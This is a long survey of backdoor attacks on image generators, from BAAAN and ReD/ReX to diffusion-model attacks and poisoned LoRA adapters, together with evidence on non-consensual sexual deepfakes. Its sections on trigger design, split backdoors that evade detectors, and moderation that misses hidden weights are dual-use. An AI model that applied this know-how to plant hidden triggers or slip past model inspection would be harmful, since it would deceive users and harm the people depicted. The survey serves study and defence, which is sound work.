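# Backdoored image generators with fake-face or pornographic targets, and the ethics of studying them

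## How a backdoored image generator works and what its target can be

An image generator is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures and then produces new ones. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into the generator and that appears only when a secret signal, the trigger, is present. The generator otherwise does what its users expect. The trigger makes it produce what researchers call the target, an output the attacker chose beforehand, such as a particular picture, a company's logo, a bloodstained scene or a pornographic image.

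Security researchers build backdoored generators to find out how well the attack works and how a defender might spot it. In most of their papers, they warn of offensive or sexual output but run the experiment with a harmless target, such as a cat, a cartoon or a handwritten digit. In a few, they use explicit images. Whether the harmless targets are adequate substitutes depends partly on how the models and the attacks work.

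### Generators and text encoders

The older experiments use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those pictures from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the training as a game between the two networks. After training, the user needs only the generator. A given list of numbers always produces the same picture, so the trigger can be a list the attacker has chosen.

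Newer work mostly concerns diffusion models, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain as a pair of processes. The forward process adds random noise to a training picture, step by step, until only noise remains. A network learns to reverse this by predicting the noise. Its training objective is to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

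Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, often across a thousand steps in the original design. An attacker can place a trigger, such as a grey box, in that starting noise.

A text-to-image model also takes a text prompt as input. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into short units and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder turns those numbers into vectors, called embeddings, that represent the prompt's meaning, and the diffusion network uses the embeddings at each denoising step. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that these papers often study, works this way. The trigger can therefore be a word, a phrase or a single character in the prompt, such as a Cyrillic letter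 that looks like a Latin one. A developer can also replace the tokenizer, the encoder or the diffusion network and keep the other two.

### Two goals in one loss

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, put the attacker's problem in formal terms. The attacker wants target fidelity, meaning that triggered inputs yield the target, and attack stealth, meaning that ordinary inputs yield what an honest model would produce. Training drives down a number called a loss, so the attacker writes one loss for each goal and adds them:

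$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

The fidelity loss is the squared distance between the triggered output and the target. The stealth loss is either the normal training loss or the distance between the model's outputs without the trigger and those of a clean copy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary quality the attacker will give up for a closer match to the target.

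Rawat and colleagues wrote this for GANs and their relatives, but the same structure covers most attacks on diffusion models. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine such attacks, use three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The text and noise terms are fidelity losses for triggers in the prompt and in the starting noise, respectively, and the utility term serves as the stealth loss. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula describes attacks on models that take no text. An early example is BadDiffusion, whose target is one chosen picture. When $\beta$ is zero, the formula describes attacks that put triggers only in the prompt.

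### Measuring the two goals

The usual measure of stealth is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced to judge GANs. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture into a list of features. The researcher then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for a set of real pictures ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$):

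$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID has two parts. The first grows when the generated pictures differ from real ones on average, and the second when they vary in a different way. A lower FID is better. In a backdoor study, the important comparison is between the backdoored model's FID on clean inputs and the model's FID before tampering.

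FID relies on features that Inception learned from ImageNet, a general photograph collection. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, a 2026 paper on combining diffusion models, collects evidence that FID can mislead on datasets far from ImageNet, including human faces. It cites a finding that FID underrates diffusion models' faces relative to human judgement. An unchanged FID is therefore weaker evidence of stealth for a face generator than for a generator of everyday scenes.

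Fidelity is easy to score when the target is one fixed picture, because the researcher can compare the output with it directly. For other targets, papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered outputs that count as the target. This rate depends on who or what judges the outputs. When Lin and colleagues used an attack called BadT2I to turn dogs into cats, its success rate was 24.8% with an image classifier as the judge and 40.3% with GPT-4o, a language model that can view images. Success rates from papers that use different judges therefore can't be used to rank attacks. The rate also doesn't measure what happens to the rest of the picture. Another attack in the benchmark scored above 95% with both judges but kept only 5.5% of the other things the prompts asked for.

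*Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) measures the trade-off between reproducing the attacker's target and preserving normal function. Its attack, CBACT2I, splits the backdoor between the text encoder and the diffusion network, and trains each part on its own weighted sum of a backdoor loss and a normal-function loss. Raising the weight on both backdoor losses from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the similarity between the triggered output and a chosen cartoon from 0.936 to 0.963, where 1 means identical. It also raised FID on clean prompts (lower is better) from 17.25 to 18.50, compared with 17.12 for the untouched model. So, at least for one cartoon on Stable Diffusion, an attacker can reproduce the target almost exactly with little loss of image quality on clean prompts.

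### How an attack reaches its users

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Truong and colleagues point out that developers train large diffusion models on pictures from many open sources, and some of those pictures may come from an attacker. *Backdooring Bias into Stable Diffusion Models*, a 2024 study of political and social bias, uses doctored pairs of images and captions. The attacker needs no access to the model but cannot control the loss. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, an attack that only poisoned a small part of the dataset placed its patch in 34.1% of triggered images and left the model with a very poor FID of 105. An attack with the same kind of target but a purpose-built training objective reached 99.6%, with an FID of 21. Lin and colleagues suspect that their long, realistic prompts hurt the weaker attack, whose inventors had tested it on short template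 sentences.

An attacker can also tamper with a component that developers download and build into their own systems. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) attacked three text-to-image systems at three depths: the tokenizer, the text encoder and the diffusion network. CBACT2I makes the tampering harder to find by splitting the backdoor between the text encoder and the diffusion network, so that neither half works alone. When Jiang and colleagues paired the backdoored diffusion network with a clean text encoder, similarity to the target on triggered prompts fell from about 0.95 to 0.11. A developer who tested the diffusion network with another supplier's encoder would see nothing wrong.

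The route that has drawn most attention lately is the public sharing site, where users exchange LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach a large model a new style or character. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) reports that a single popular adapter can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, and that the sites generally have no procedure for finding backdoors. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on two large sites. They found that users choose adapters by preview pictures and download counts, and that the sites' moderation covers these visible features but not the weights inside the file. Their poisoned adapters passed undetected and worked nearly every time. The hidden behaviour also survived more than five merges with other adapters, so people with no ill intent could pass it on. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to the sites.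 Their evidence shows that attackers could use this route, but it comes from the researchers' own adapters, not from a malicious one found in circulation.

*LoRango* (2026) applies CBACT2I's split design to adapters. Each of the attack's two files looks useful and harmless by itself, but loading them together redirects the images. The partner file is the trigger, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual.

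### The form of the target

Papers classify targets differently. Lin and colleagues list five types. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a study of models with several text encoders, lists four. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defences, describes three for models without text input. Most of these types fit under four headings.

| Form | Effect of the trigger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
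| One fixed picture | The same image appears, whatever else the input asks for | A cartoon character |
| A class or distribution | Each output is new but belongs to a set the attacker chose | Horses, handwritten sevens, faces |
| A replacement prompt | The model illustrates the attacker's sentence and ignores the user's | An unrelated scene |
| An added or changed attribute | The user's scene stays and one element of it changes | A painter's style, a logo, a second animal, a different action |

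The target class may be one that the clean model already generates or one that was absent from its training data. *Diff-Cleanse* gives the example of a generator trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, which already generates horses but was not trained on handwritten sevens.

The form of the target affects how easily a defender can find the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues ran three detection methods on CBACT2I, using 3,000 prompts of which 60 contained the trigger. The detectors' F1 scores, which reflect both missed triggers and false alarms, were between 87% and 98% when the target was a fixed picture, but only between 14% and 17% when it was a Van Gogh style. The detectors look for a trigger that takes over the whole image, and a change of style leaves the main content in place. A fixed cartoon is the most convenient target for an experiment, but it may make defences look better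 than they would against a subtler attack.

### The content of the target

Targets range from harmless stand-ins, through faces, brands and social bias, to violence and nudity. A face may be the target, or it may simply be what the generator normally makes, as in one early GAN attack on a generator of human faces.

BAGM is the standard example of a backdoor whose target is a brand. Vice and colleagues imagined a fast-food company paying for its logo to appear in generated pictures. They used ordinary words as triggers, so that "burger" called up McDonald's, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola, and drew the training material from 1,376 branded photographs they had collected. The strongest attack on Stable Diffusion altered the text encoder. An image classifier found the brand in 88% of the pictures this attack generated from prompts with a trigger, about six times the rate for the clean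 model. An automatic captioning program mentioned the brand in 39% of its captions for the same attack. The pictures nearly always still showed the food or drink named in the prompt, which makes this kind of target hard for users to notice.

Jiang and colleagues used CBACT2I to produce biased and violent images as well as advertising. The trigger "doctor" produced white male doctors, "dog" produced bloody scenes, and "electric car" added a Tesla logo. GPT-4o judged 100 images for each trigger and rated 97%, 98% and 94% as successes, respectively. These samples are small, and the bias figure is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues show only sample pictures from the clean model, not a count of how often it produces white male doctors. *Backdooring Bias into Stable Diffusion Models* covers political, age, gender and racial bias. One of its targets is a president who is always bald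 and wears a red tie.

Chen and colleagues' targets included brand logos, links to fraudulent websites, and sexual and bloody images. They put the sexual and bloody images behind a secret key, and blurred or masked the explicit pictures in print.

Nothing in the weighted sum of losses refers to what the target depicts, so a procedure that can tie a trigger to a cat should also be able to tie it to something worse. This is the best argument for using harmless stand-ins, but it is weaker on success rates than on the mechanism. Lin and colleagues found that a target which conflicts with the prompt, such as a cat where the user asked for a dog, is harder to achieve than one that can appear alongside it, such as black-and-white colouring. Success also depends on what the original model has learned. The tokenizer attack in BAGM trains nothing and only changes which words reach the encoder. It succeeded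 88% of the time on DeepFloyd-IF, one of the three systems, and 47% on Stable Diffusion. Vice and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that DeepFloyd-IF had already seen the brands in training. By the same reasoning, an attack of this kind could make a model produce nudity only if the model had already learned to draw it.

### Who can be hurt

In most of these papers, the victim is the unwitting user, who may see something shocking or something so ordinary that it goes unnoticed, like a logo on a coffee cup. Vice and colleagues worry more about the images that go unnoticed, because they can shift opinions about a product or a politician.

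The model's owner, or a company that deploys it, stands to lose reputation and money. *Diff-Cleanse* gives the example of a firm that faces legal trouble after its image service produces harmful content. Rawat and colleagues argue that the backdoor can do damage even if no target image ever appears, because a compliance officer who learned that the model could produce offensive or illegal pictures would shut it down at once. If the company had trained other systems on the model's output, it might have to show that the training data contained no target images, or scrap those systems.

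A person whose face or body appears in the target is neither the model's user nor its owner and may never learn that it exists. The papers barely discuss this person. Chen and colleagues, for instance, treat users as victims, sites as defenders and the supplier of the poisoned adapter as the adversary, but give no role to anyone depicted. This omission is harmless when the target is a cartoon, but a sexual image of a real person hurts the person depicted most.

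### Jailbreaks and openly pornographic models

A backdoor is a change to the model itself, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt that gets forbidden content out of an unaltered system whose makers tried to prevent it. Truong and colleagues likewise distinguish attackers who can alter the model's parameters from those who can only craft its inputs. A developer can respond to a jailbreak with better filters or further training, while a backdoor calls for inspecting the model and checking where it came from.

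A model openly trained for pornography has no backdoor either, because nothing about it is hidden. The same is true of openly shared models that imitate real people, even if they do harm. A trigger word alone doesn't make a model backdoored, since ordinary LoRA adapters also have trigger words, which their makers list for anyone to use. In a backdoored adapter, the attacker keeps the word secret and doesn't disclose what it does. The distinction is less clear in one scenario from Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker hides a pornographic function inside a popular, innocent-looking adapter and sells the trigger word. Buyers get what an openly pornographic model would have given them, but the site's moderators, who review the preview pictures, find nothing to remove.

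## Sexual images of real people: the tools, the scale and the harm

For several years people have openly shared models that imitate real individuals. Someone collects photographs of a woman, trains a LoRA adapter on them and uploads the file under her name. Anyone who loads it into a general image generator can make new pictures of her in whatever scene they describe. Such a picture is a deepfake, a synthetic image that appears to show an identifiable person. If it is sexual and she has not agreed to it, it is also non-consensual intimate imagery, which includes real private pictures as well as generated ones.

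### Models of identifiable people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these models without running any of them. They began with Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, where uploaders could tag a model "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all models with this tag were built to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, so they treated every model with the tag as a deepfake model and collected its public details through the site's programming interface.

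They found 34,439 such models, 80% of them LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022, and the supply was still growing, with nearly 2,400 uploads in December 2024 alone. A small group of accounts had uploaded many of the models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one model, while a single account had contributed 975. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar total. Of the 221,304 items it surveyed on Civitai, 33,804 (15%) imitated a real person.

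The people depicted were nearly all women. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 97 imitated a woman, one imitated a man and two covered mixed groups. Most of the subjects worked in film, television or music, while 14 were performers in pornography and 13 were internet personalities. Further down the list, the term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than a thousand models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

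Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so Hawkins and colleagues had to look for indirect signs of sexual intent. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models, "nude" on only 77 and "nsfw" on 46. The explicit tags may have been rare more because of the site's rules than because of the uploaders' intentions. Those rules covered the pictures on display but not what a model could produce after download, so an uploader could comply by posting a clothed preview. Some descriptions were more open. One uploader wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the results tended to be explicit too.

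To check the pattern on a smaller set, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 models by hand. All were versions of Stable Diffusion or of Flux, a newer open model released in August 2024. They came from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models. About 2,080 of them imitated identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of the people imitated, 96% were women. About 200 of these deepfake models were on Hugging Face, and the rest were on Civitai.

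Hawkins and colleagues generated no images because they did not want to add to the harm they were studying. So they can't say how many of the models produce convincing sexual pictures, or how often people use them for that. A download may lead to no images or to thousands. The count also depends on honest tagging and leaves out models people trained at home or shared privately. The count is good evidence of how easily a person can obtain a model of a particular woman, but much weaker evidence of how many sexual images exist.

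### What the sites changed

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment companies and to new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users copied them during that time. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

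Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, when journalists sent the company a list of offending models in July 2025, it removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders. Removing all of them would still not have deleted the copies on users' computers.

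A user no longer needs a separate model for each person, because a general image editor can alter any photograph. The main evidence on these editors is *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face "Spaces", small web applications that run a model for the visitor. The investigators examined the most widely used image-editing Spaces and created some of their own. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. Only 3% of the Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. The investigators also tested nine leading editing models on a picture of a person who does not exist, and seven of them undressed the person.

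Two days after the audit appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review a Space had to pass before the public could use it. In August AI Forensics added a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, to show that Hugging Face could screen for them.

### Members of parliament

Counts of models and requests show supply and demand, but not how many people have become targets. Two audits of European politicians by Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, come closer to showing this because they start from a complete list of names.

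In July 2026, Shultz (2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*) searched for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. Shultz ran the searches through Google's programming interface, without contacting the people behind the sites or downloading the images. As a control, Shultz searched for 100 invented names. Seven matched real adult performers and the rest produced nothing, which suggests that the sites do not return a page for any name.

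The search linked 147 members to deepfake pornography: 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (one in 500). After adjustment for age, perceived migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, the odds for women were 33 times those for men. Among the women, ministers and party leaders were more likely to be targeted than their junior colleagues. Rates were no lower in countries with laws aimed specifically at deepfakes.

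In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in late September for the 720 members of the European Parliament, with a longer list of sites. They found deepfake pornography linked to 50 members, including about one in six of the women.

"Linked" covers much more than the existence of a fake picture. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the researchers directly found fake sexual images or videos in 38 cases in the national parliaments. In the European Parliament, they found such images of eight members.

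| | National parliaments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Members searched | 5,872 | 720 |
| Websites searched | 160 | 200 |
| Members with any link to deepfake pornography | 147 (138 women, 9 men) | 50 (46 women, 4 men) |
| Members with fake sexual imagery found online | 38 | 8 (all women) |

The other cases vary in seriousness. Twenty-two members of the European Parliament had a page on what the auditors call a gateway site, which puts a politician's biography or official portrait beside a link to an app that undresses people in photographs. Such a page encourages visitors to make the image, whether or not anyone has done so. For 37 members, Google still listed a result whose content was no longer there. Some of that content may never have existed, since a website can use a politician's name just to attract searches. Google also listed results for 26 members from websites that authorities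 had shut down. A member could fall into several of these groups.

Confirmed imagery therefore affected roughly one national parliamentarian in 155 and one member of the European Parliament in 90. Those figures probably understate how many have been victims, because the method misses private chats, deleted pictures and any site outside the list. But "one in six women" is too high if read as the share who have a fake nude online. The difference between women and men is large on either reading. An earlier count in the United States showed a similar imbalance. American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports over 35,000 items depicting 26 members, including nearly one in six of the women and one in 386 of the men.

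### The Grok episode

Civitai's users had to find and install a model, but at the end of 2025 the social network X gave all its users a similar ability. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could already post images on X. On 29 December, according to The Independent, users gained a feature for altering real photographs, which could remove people's clothes or put them into sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

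The best-known figure for what happened in between, three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in those 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and the Center applied that share to the total. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the same method gave an estimate of more than 23,000.

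The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. It ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January, one to find images of women and the other to identify which were sexual. Staff then checked a selection by hand. The two estimates don't conflict, because they cover different periods and count different groups of people. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a third sample, of more than 20,000 images, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

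With a random sample of 20,000, chance error is small, and the larger uncertainty is about what the images were. A swimsuit picture could count as sexualised, and a user might have asked for an edited picture of herself. According to the news digest Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Shultz cites the figure as three million non-consensual deepfakes, which is more than the method can support. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would still be tens of thousands or more in 11 days.

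### Reports from under-18s

In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a confidential service run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline. Since 2025, the form has let them say they think an image is fake. According to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in all of 2025 included at least one image the child believed was fake, compared with 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the material in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

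"Faked" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and the analysts confirm whether an image is illegal, not how it was made. Growing awareness of the service may also explain part of the rise. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) separately counts material that its analysts identified as AI-generated, and gives 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before.

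### The harm to the person depicted

Victims describe the distress as a loss of control over who has seen them. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes Julie, a 31-year-old journalist in Rio de Janeiro who was targeted with many fake nude photographs. Whenever she stepped into a lift full of men afterwards, she wondered whether they had seen the pictures. When victims look for help, people often blame them for having posted photographs of themselves, or police officers think they are overreacting. Children who call Childline about fake images are often frightened and ashamed, according to Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the children's charity that runs the helpline. Some are also blackmailed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove* describes offenders who demand money and threaten to expose a child's nude images.

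The evidence on public life and work is less direct. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the German organisation HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work entirely. That figure covers all kinds of threats and harassment, so it doesn't measure how much deepfakes contribute. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, says the abuse has driven many people out of public life or their careers and that some have taken their own lives, but gives no figures. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* also describes a chilling effect across society. Counts of victims would not include women who decide not to stand for office because of what happened to others.

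Removal is slow and falls largely on the victim, who must first find the images. Under European data protection law, each deletion request covers only one web address and one person. A search for a politician's name can also link the politician to pornography after the pictures are gone. More than a month after authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google. *Perpetuating Misogyny* adds that many of the people whose likenesses circulate are minor internet personalities, who may not have the money to pursue every copy.

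None of this harm requires anyone to think the picture is real. Julie worried in the lift that the men had seen it. Rochel reports that Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who was herself a target, told a news agency that the victims had been undressed against their will, although she and her audience knew the images were fake. Such a picture sexualises a recognisable person who never agreed to it, and strangers can use it for humiliation or arousal whether or not they believe it is real. The gateway sites even advertise that the images are fake, since they offer a tool for making them.

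The harm can be worse when people believe the image is real. An employer or a relative who takes it for a genuine photograph may act on it, and a blackmailer gains leverage if the victim expects others to be fooled. If everybody assumed that such pictures were synthetic, that would do little about the humiliation, though it could protect a victim's reputation for truthfulness or fidelity. The assumption also gives people who share the pictures an excuse to call them a joke. An "AI-generated" label has the same limitation, because viewers who know the picture is fake still see the face and the body.

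### What a backdoor would add

A person who only wants sexual images of someone doesn't need a backdoor. Free editors will undress an ordinary photograph, copies of the banned adapters still circulate, and people can also pay for help. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studies a Civitai feature through which users commission content from one another. Building a backdoor takes more skill than any of this, and anyone able to train a hidden function into a model could more easily train the same function without hiding it and keep the model private.

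This comparison weakens a common justification in the backdoor literature, that the attack could let malicious people produce pornography, because they can already do so. The threat has to lie in what a hidden trigger does that an open tool cannot, and the most obvious difference is who sees the result. Unlike an undressing app, which gives the image to the person who asked for it, a backdoor can show it to someone who typed an innocent word, perhaps a child doing homework or a colleague of the woman depicted.

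A backdoor could also shift the blame. During the Grok episode, the public was angry at X and xAI, which had chosen to release the feature. An outsider who planted the same behaviour in a competitor's model could provoke similar anger at a company that never chose to offer it, or could threaten to do so and demand money. A company with poor safeguards, or a user caught with illegal pictures, could also falsely claim that a hidden trigger was responsible, and investigators would struggle to disprove this without examining the model.

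As sites have tightened their rules, uploaders have gained more reason to disguise models of real people. They had little need to while Civitai allowed such models, but since the ban they have had a reason to try the scheme that Chen and colleagues describe, in which buyers pay for a secret trigger word. The countermeasures now under discussion would not necessarily catch it. For example, a tester like AI Forensics' prototype would miss a backdoored model unless the test happened to include the trigger. A victim would also find it harder to get the model removed, because the removal system depends on her finding the material. She has no way to search for a file that carries somebody else's description and generates her face only when a user enters the trigger.

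For an attacker whose aim is distribution, though, it is much simpler to use private channels or upload again under another name, and the migration to Hugging Face shows that these methods work. Concealment is therefore a plausible motive for a backdoor, but probably not a common one. The evidence on tools can't show how often anyone has acted on that motive. Hawkins and colleagues read names, tags and descriptions, and the parliamentary audits searched for names on known websites. Neither method could reveal a hidden trigger, and Chen and colleagues made the backdoored adapters they tested. The images of parliamentarians, the Grok pictures and the children's reports are evidence of the harm that sexual fakes do, but not that backdoored generators have caused any of it.

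## The first backdoored GANs, with faces and devil icons as targets

The first backdoored image generators were GANs that took no text prompt, so the attacker had to put the trigger in the noise vector, the list of random numbers the generator takes as input.

### One generator and two discriminators

*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such attack. It assumes an attacker who controls the training and later triggers the backdoor by setting the last number in the noise vector to −100. The other numbers stay random, so the attacker can still get a different picture each time.

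Salem and colleagues trained the generator $G$ against two discriminators. The usual one, $D$, compares ordinary output with real pictures of the normal kind, while the added one, $D_{bd}$, compares triggered output with real pictures of the target kind. The generator learns by making the following combination of their realism scores as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(G(z))\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))\right]$$

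$z$ is an ordinary noise vector and $z_{bd}$ contains the trigger. The first half rewards stealth and the second rewards fidelity, with equal weight. Because $D_{bd}$ accepts anything that resembles the target collection, the generator learns to make new pictures like those in the collection. Salem and colleagues also tried a single picture as the target, and the generator reproduced it with almost no error.

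Salem and colleagues ran the face experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and made its "female" class the target. The generator produced faces of both sexes until the trigger appeared, and then only women's. This is a mild target, since a clean generator already makes women's faces and the trigger only excludes men's. They were worried about fairness, for example if an attacker skewed the artificial data a company generates, and didn't mention pornography.

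| Training pictures | Target | FID without the trigger | Compared with a clean GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Digits 0 to 4 | 4.4 | 0.8% worse |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | Cars, birds and planes | 8.7 | 1.25% better |
| CelebA (faces) | Women | 5.5 | About 2% better |

The FID figures describe ordinary output, so they are evidence that the backdoor is stealthy, not that the trigger works well. For triggered output, Salem and colleagues report FIDs slightly worse than those of a clean GAN making the same kind of picture.

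All three targets were subsets of what the generator already made. Salem and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 generator to produce handwritten digits when triggered, which is more relevant to offensive content because the target came from outside CIFAR-10. The digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's. The FID for ordinary output was again 8.7, but here they describe it as 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. The two comparisons imply different clean baselines, roughly 8.8 and 8.6, so differences of one or two per cent are probably variation between training runs.

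### Three ways to hide a devil

Rawat and colleagues, at IBM Research, objected that BAAAN requires the attacker to train a GAN from scratch with an extra discriminator, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. They wanted to know whether an attacker could corrupt a generator that someone else had trained. Their paper appeared in 2021, with a shorter version at a European security conference in 2022.

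They state the attacker's two goals, fidelity and stealth, in terms of probability distributions. If $G^*$ is the corrupted generator, then

$$G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \quad \text{for} \quad Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$$

$$G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \quad \text{for} \quad Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

The first line is the fidelity goal and the second is the stealth goal. $P_{\text{sample}}$ is the usual distribution of noise vectors, and $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the usual pictures. If the target pictures and the usual ones never overlap, perfect stealth requires that usual sampling has zero probability of hitting a trigger. Any single vector of 100 continuous random numbers has probability zero, so even an unremarkable noise vector can be the trigger.

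Rawat and colleagues first considered two crude attacks. One was poisoning the training data, which worked only when at least a tenth of the data was poisoned, and that much poisoning destabilised training. The other puts a second generator behind a switch that recognises the trigger. It achieves both goals perfectly, and nobody could find it by looking at the pictures, but anyone who inspects the model's structure will see the extra branch.

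The paper's own three attacks all use a weighted sum of a stealth loss and a fidelity loss. TrAIL trains a new generator with the fidelity loss added to the normal objective, so the attacker needs the training data. ReD retrains a finished generator to reproduce its original outputs on everything except the trigger. ReX also starts from a finished generator, but keeps the original weights fixed and trains only some added units. An attacker can use ReD or ReX without the original training data.

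The main tests used a small, colourful icon of a devil's face as the target. The choice was technical rather than ethical. The icon looks nothing like a digit or a CIFAR-10 photograph, so a clean generator could not easily produce it by accident. The table gives the results for the digit generator. Distances are squared differences from the icon, and zero would be an exact copy.

| Digit generator | Distance of triggered output | FID on ordinary inputs | Closest of a million random outputs | Closest output found by a targeted search |
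|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | 0.14 | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | 0.16 | 7.88 | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.41 | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |

Every attack reproduced the icon almost exactly, and only BAAAN noticeably reduced the quality of ordinary output. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Rawat and colleagues also hid a whole class of pictures in the digit generator, so that triggered inputs produced items of clothing. ReD did this better than ReX, with an FID of 0.97 against 3.67. The generator that supplied the clothing pictures scored 0.41. They had less success moving the trigger with TrAIL. When they used a vector of zeros as the trigger, the FID of the digit generator's ordinary output rose to 278.

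### Looking for the target by sampling

An obvious defence is to generate many pictures and look at them. Suppose that a random input gives the target with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent samples include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at one million, this probability is about 63%. The defender would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance and 4.6 million for 99%. A person viewing one picture a second without breaks would take more than 11 days to look through the first million. Software is faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

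For a well-made backdoor, $p$ is far below one in a million. It isn't quite zero in practice, because small changes to a standard network's input make small changes to its output, so inputs close to the trigger also give odd pictures. Rawat and colleagues prove that this leaves some chance of detection under fairly general conditions, but they also give an example of how small that chance can be. Suppose the backdoor affects so many inputs that every vector of only positive numbers gives a suspicious picture. Each random number is positive half the time, so a vector of 128 numbers is all positive with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. A defender who checked a billion pictures every second would need about $10^{22}$ years on average to find one.

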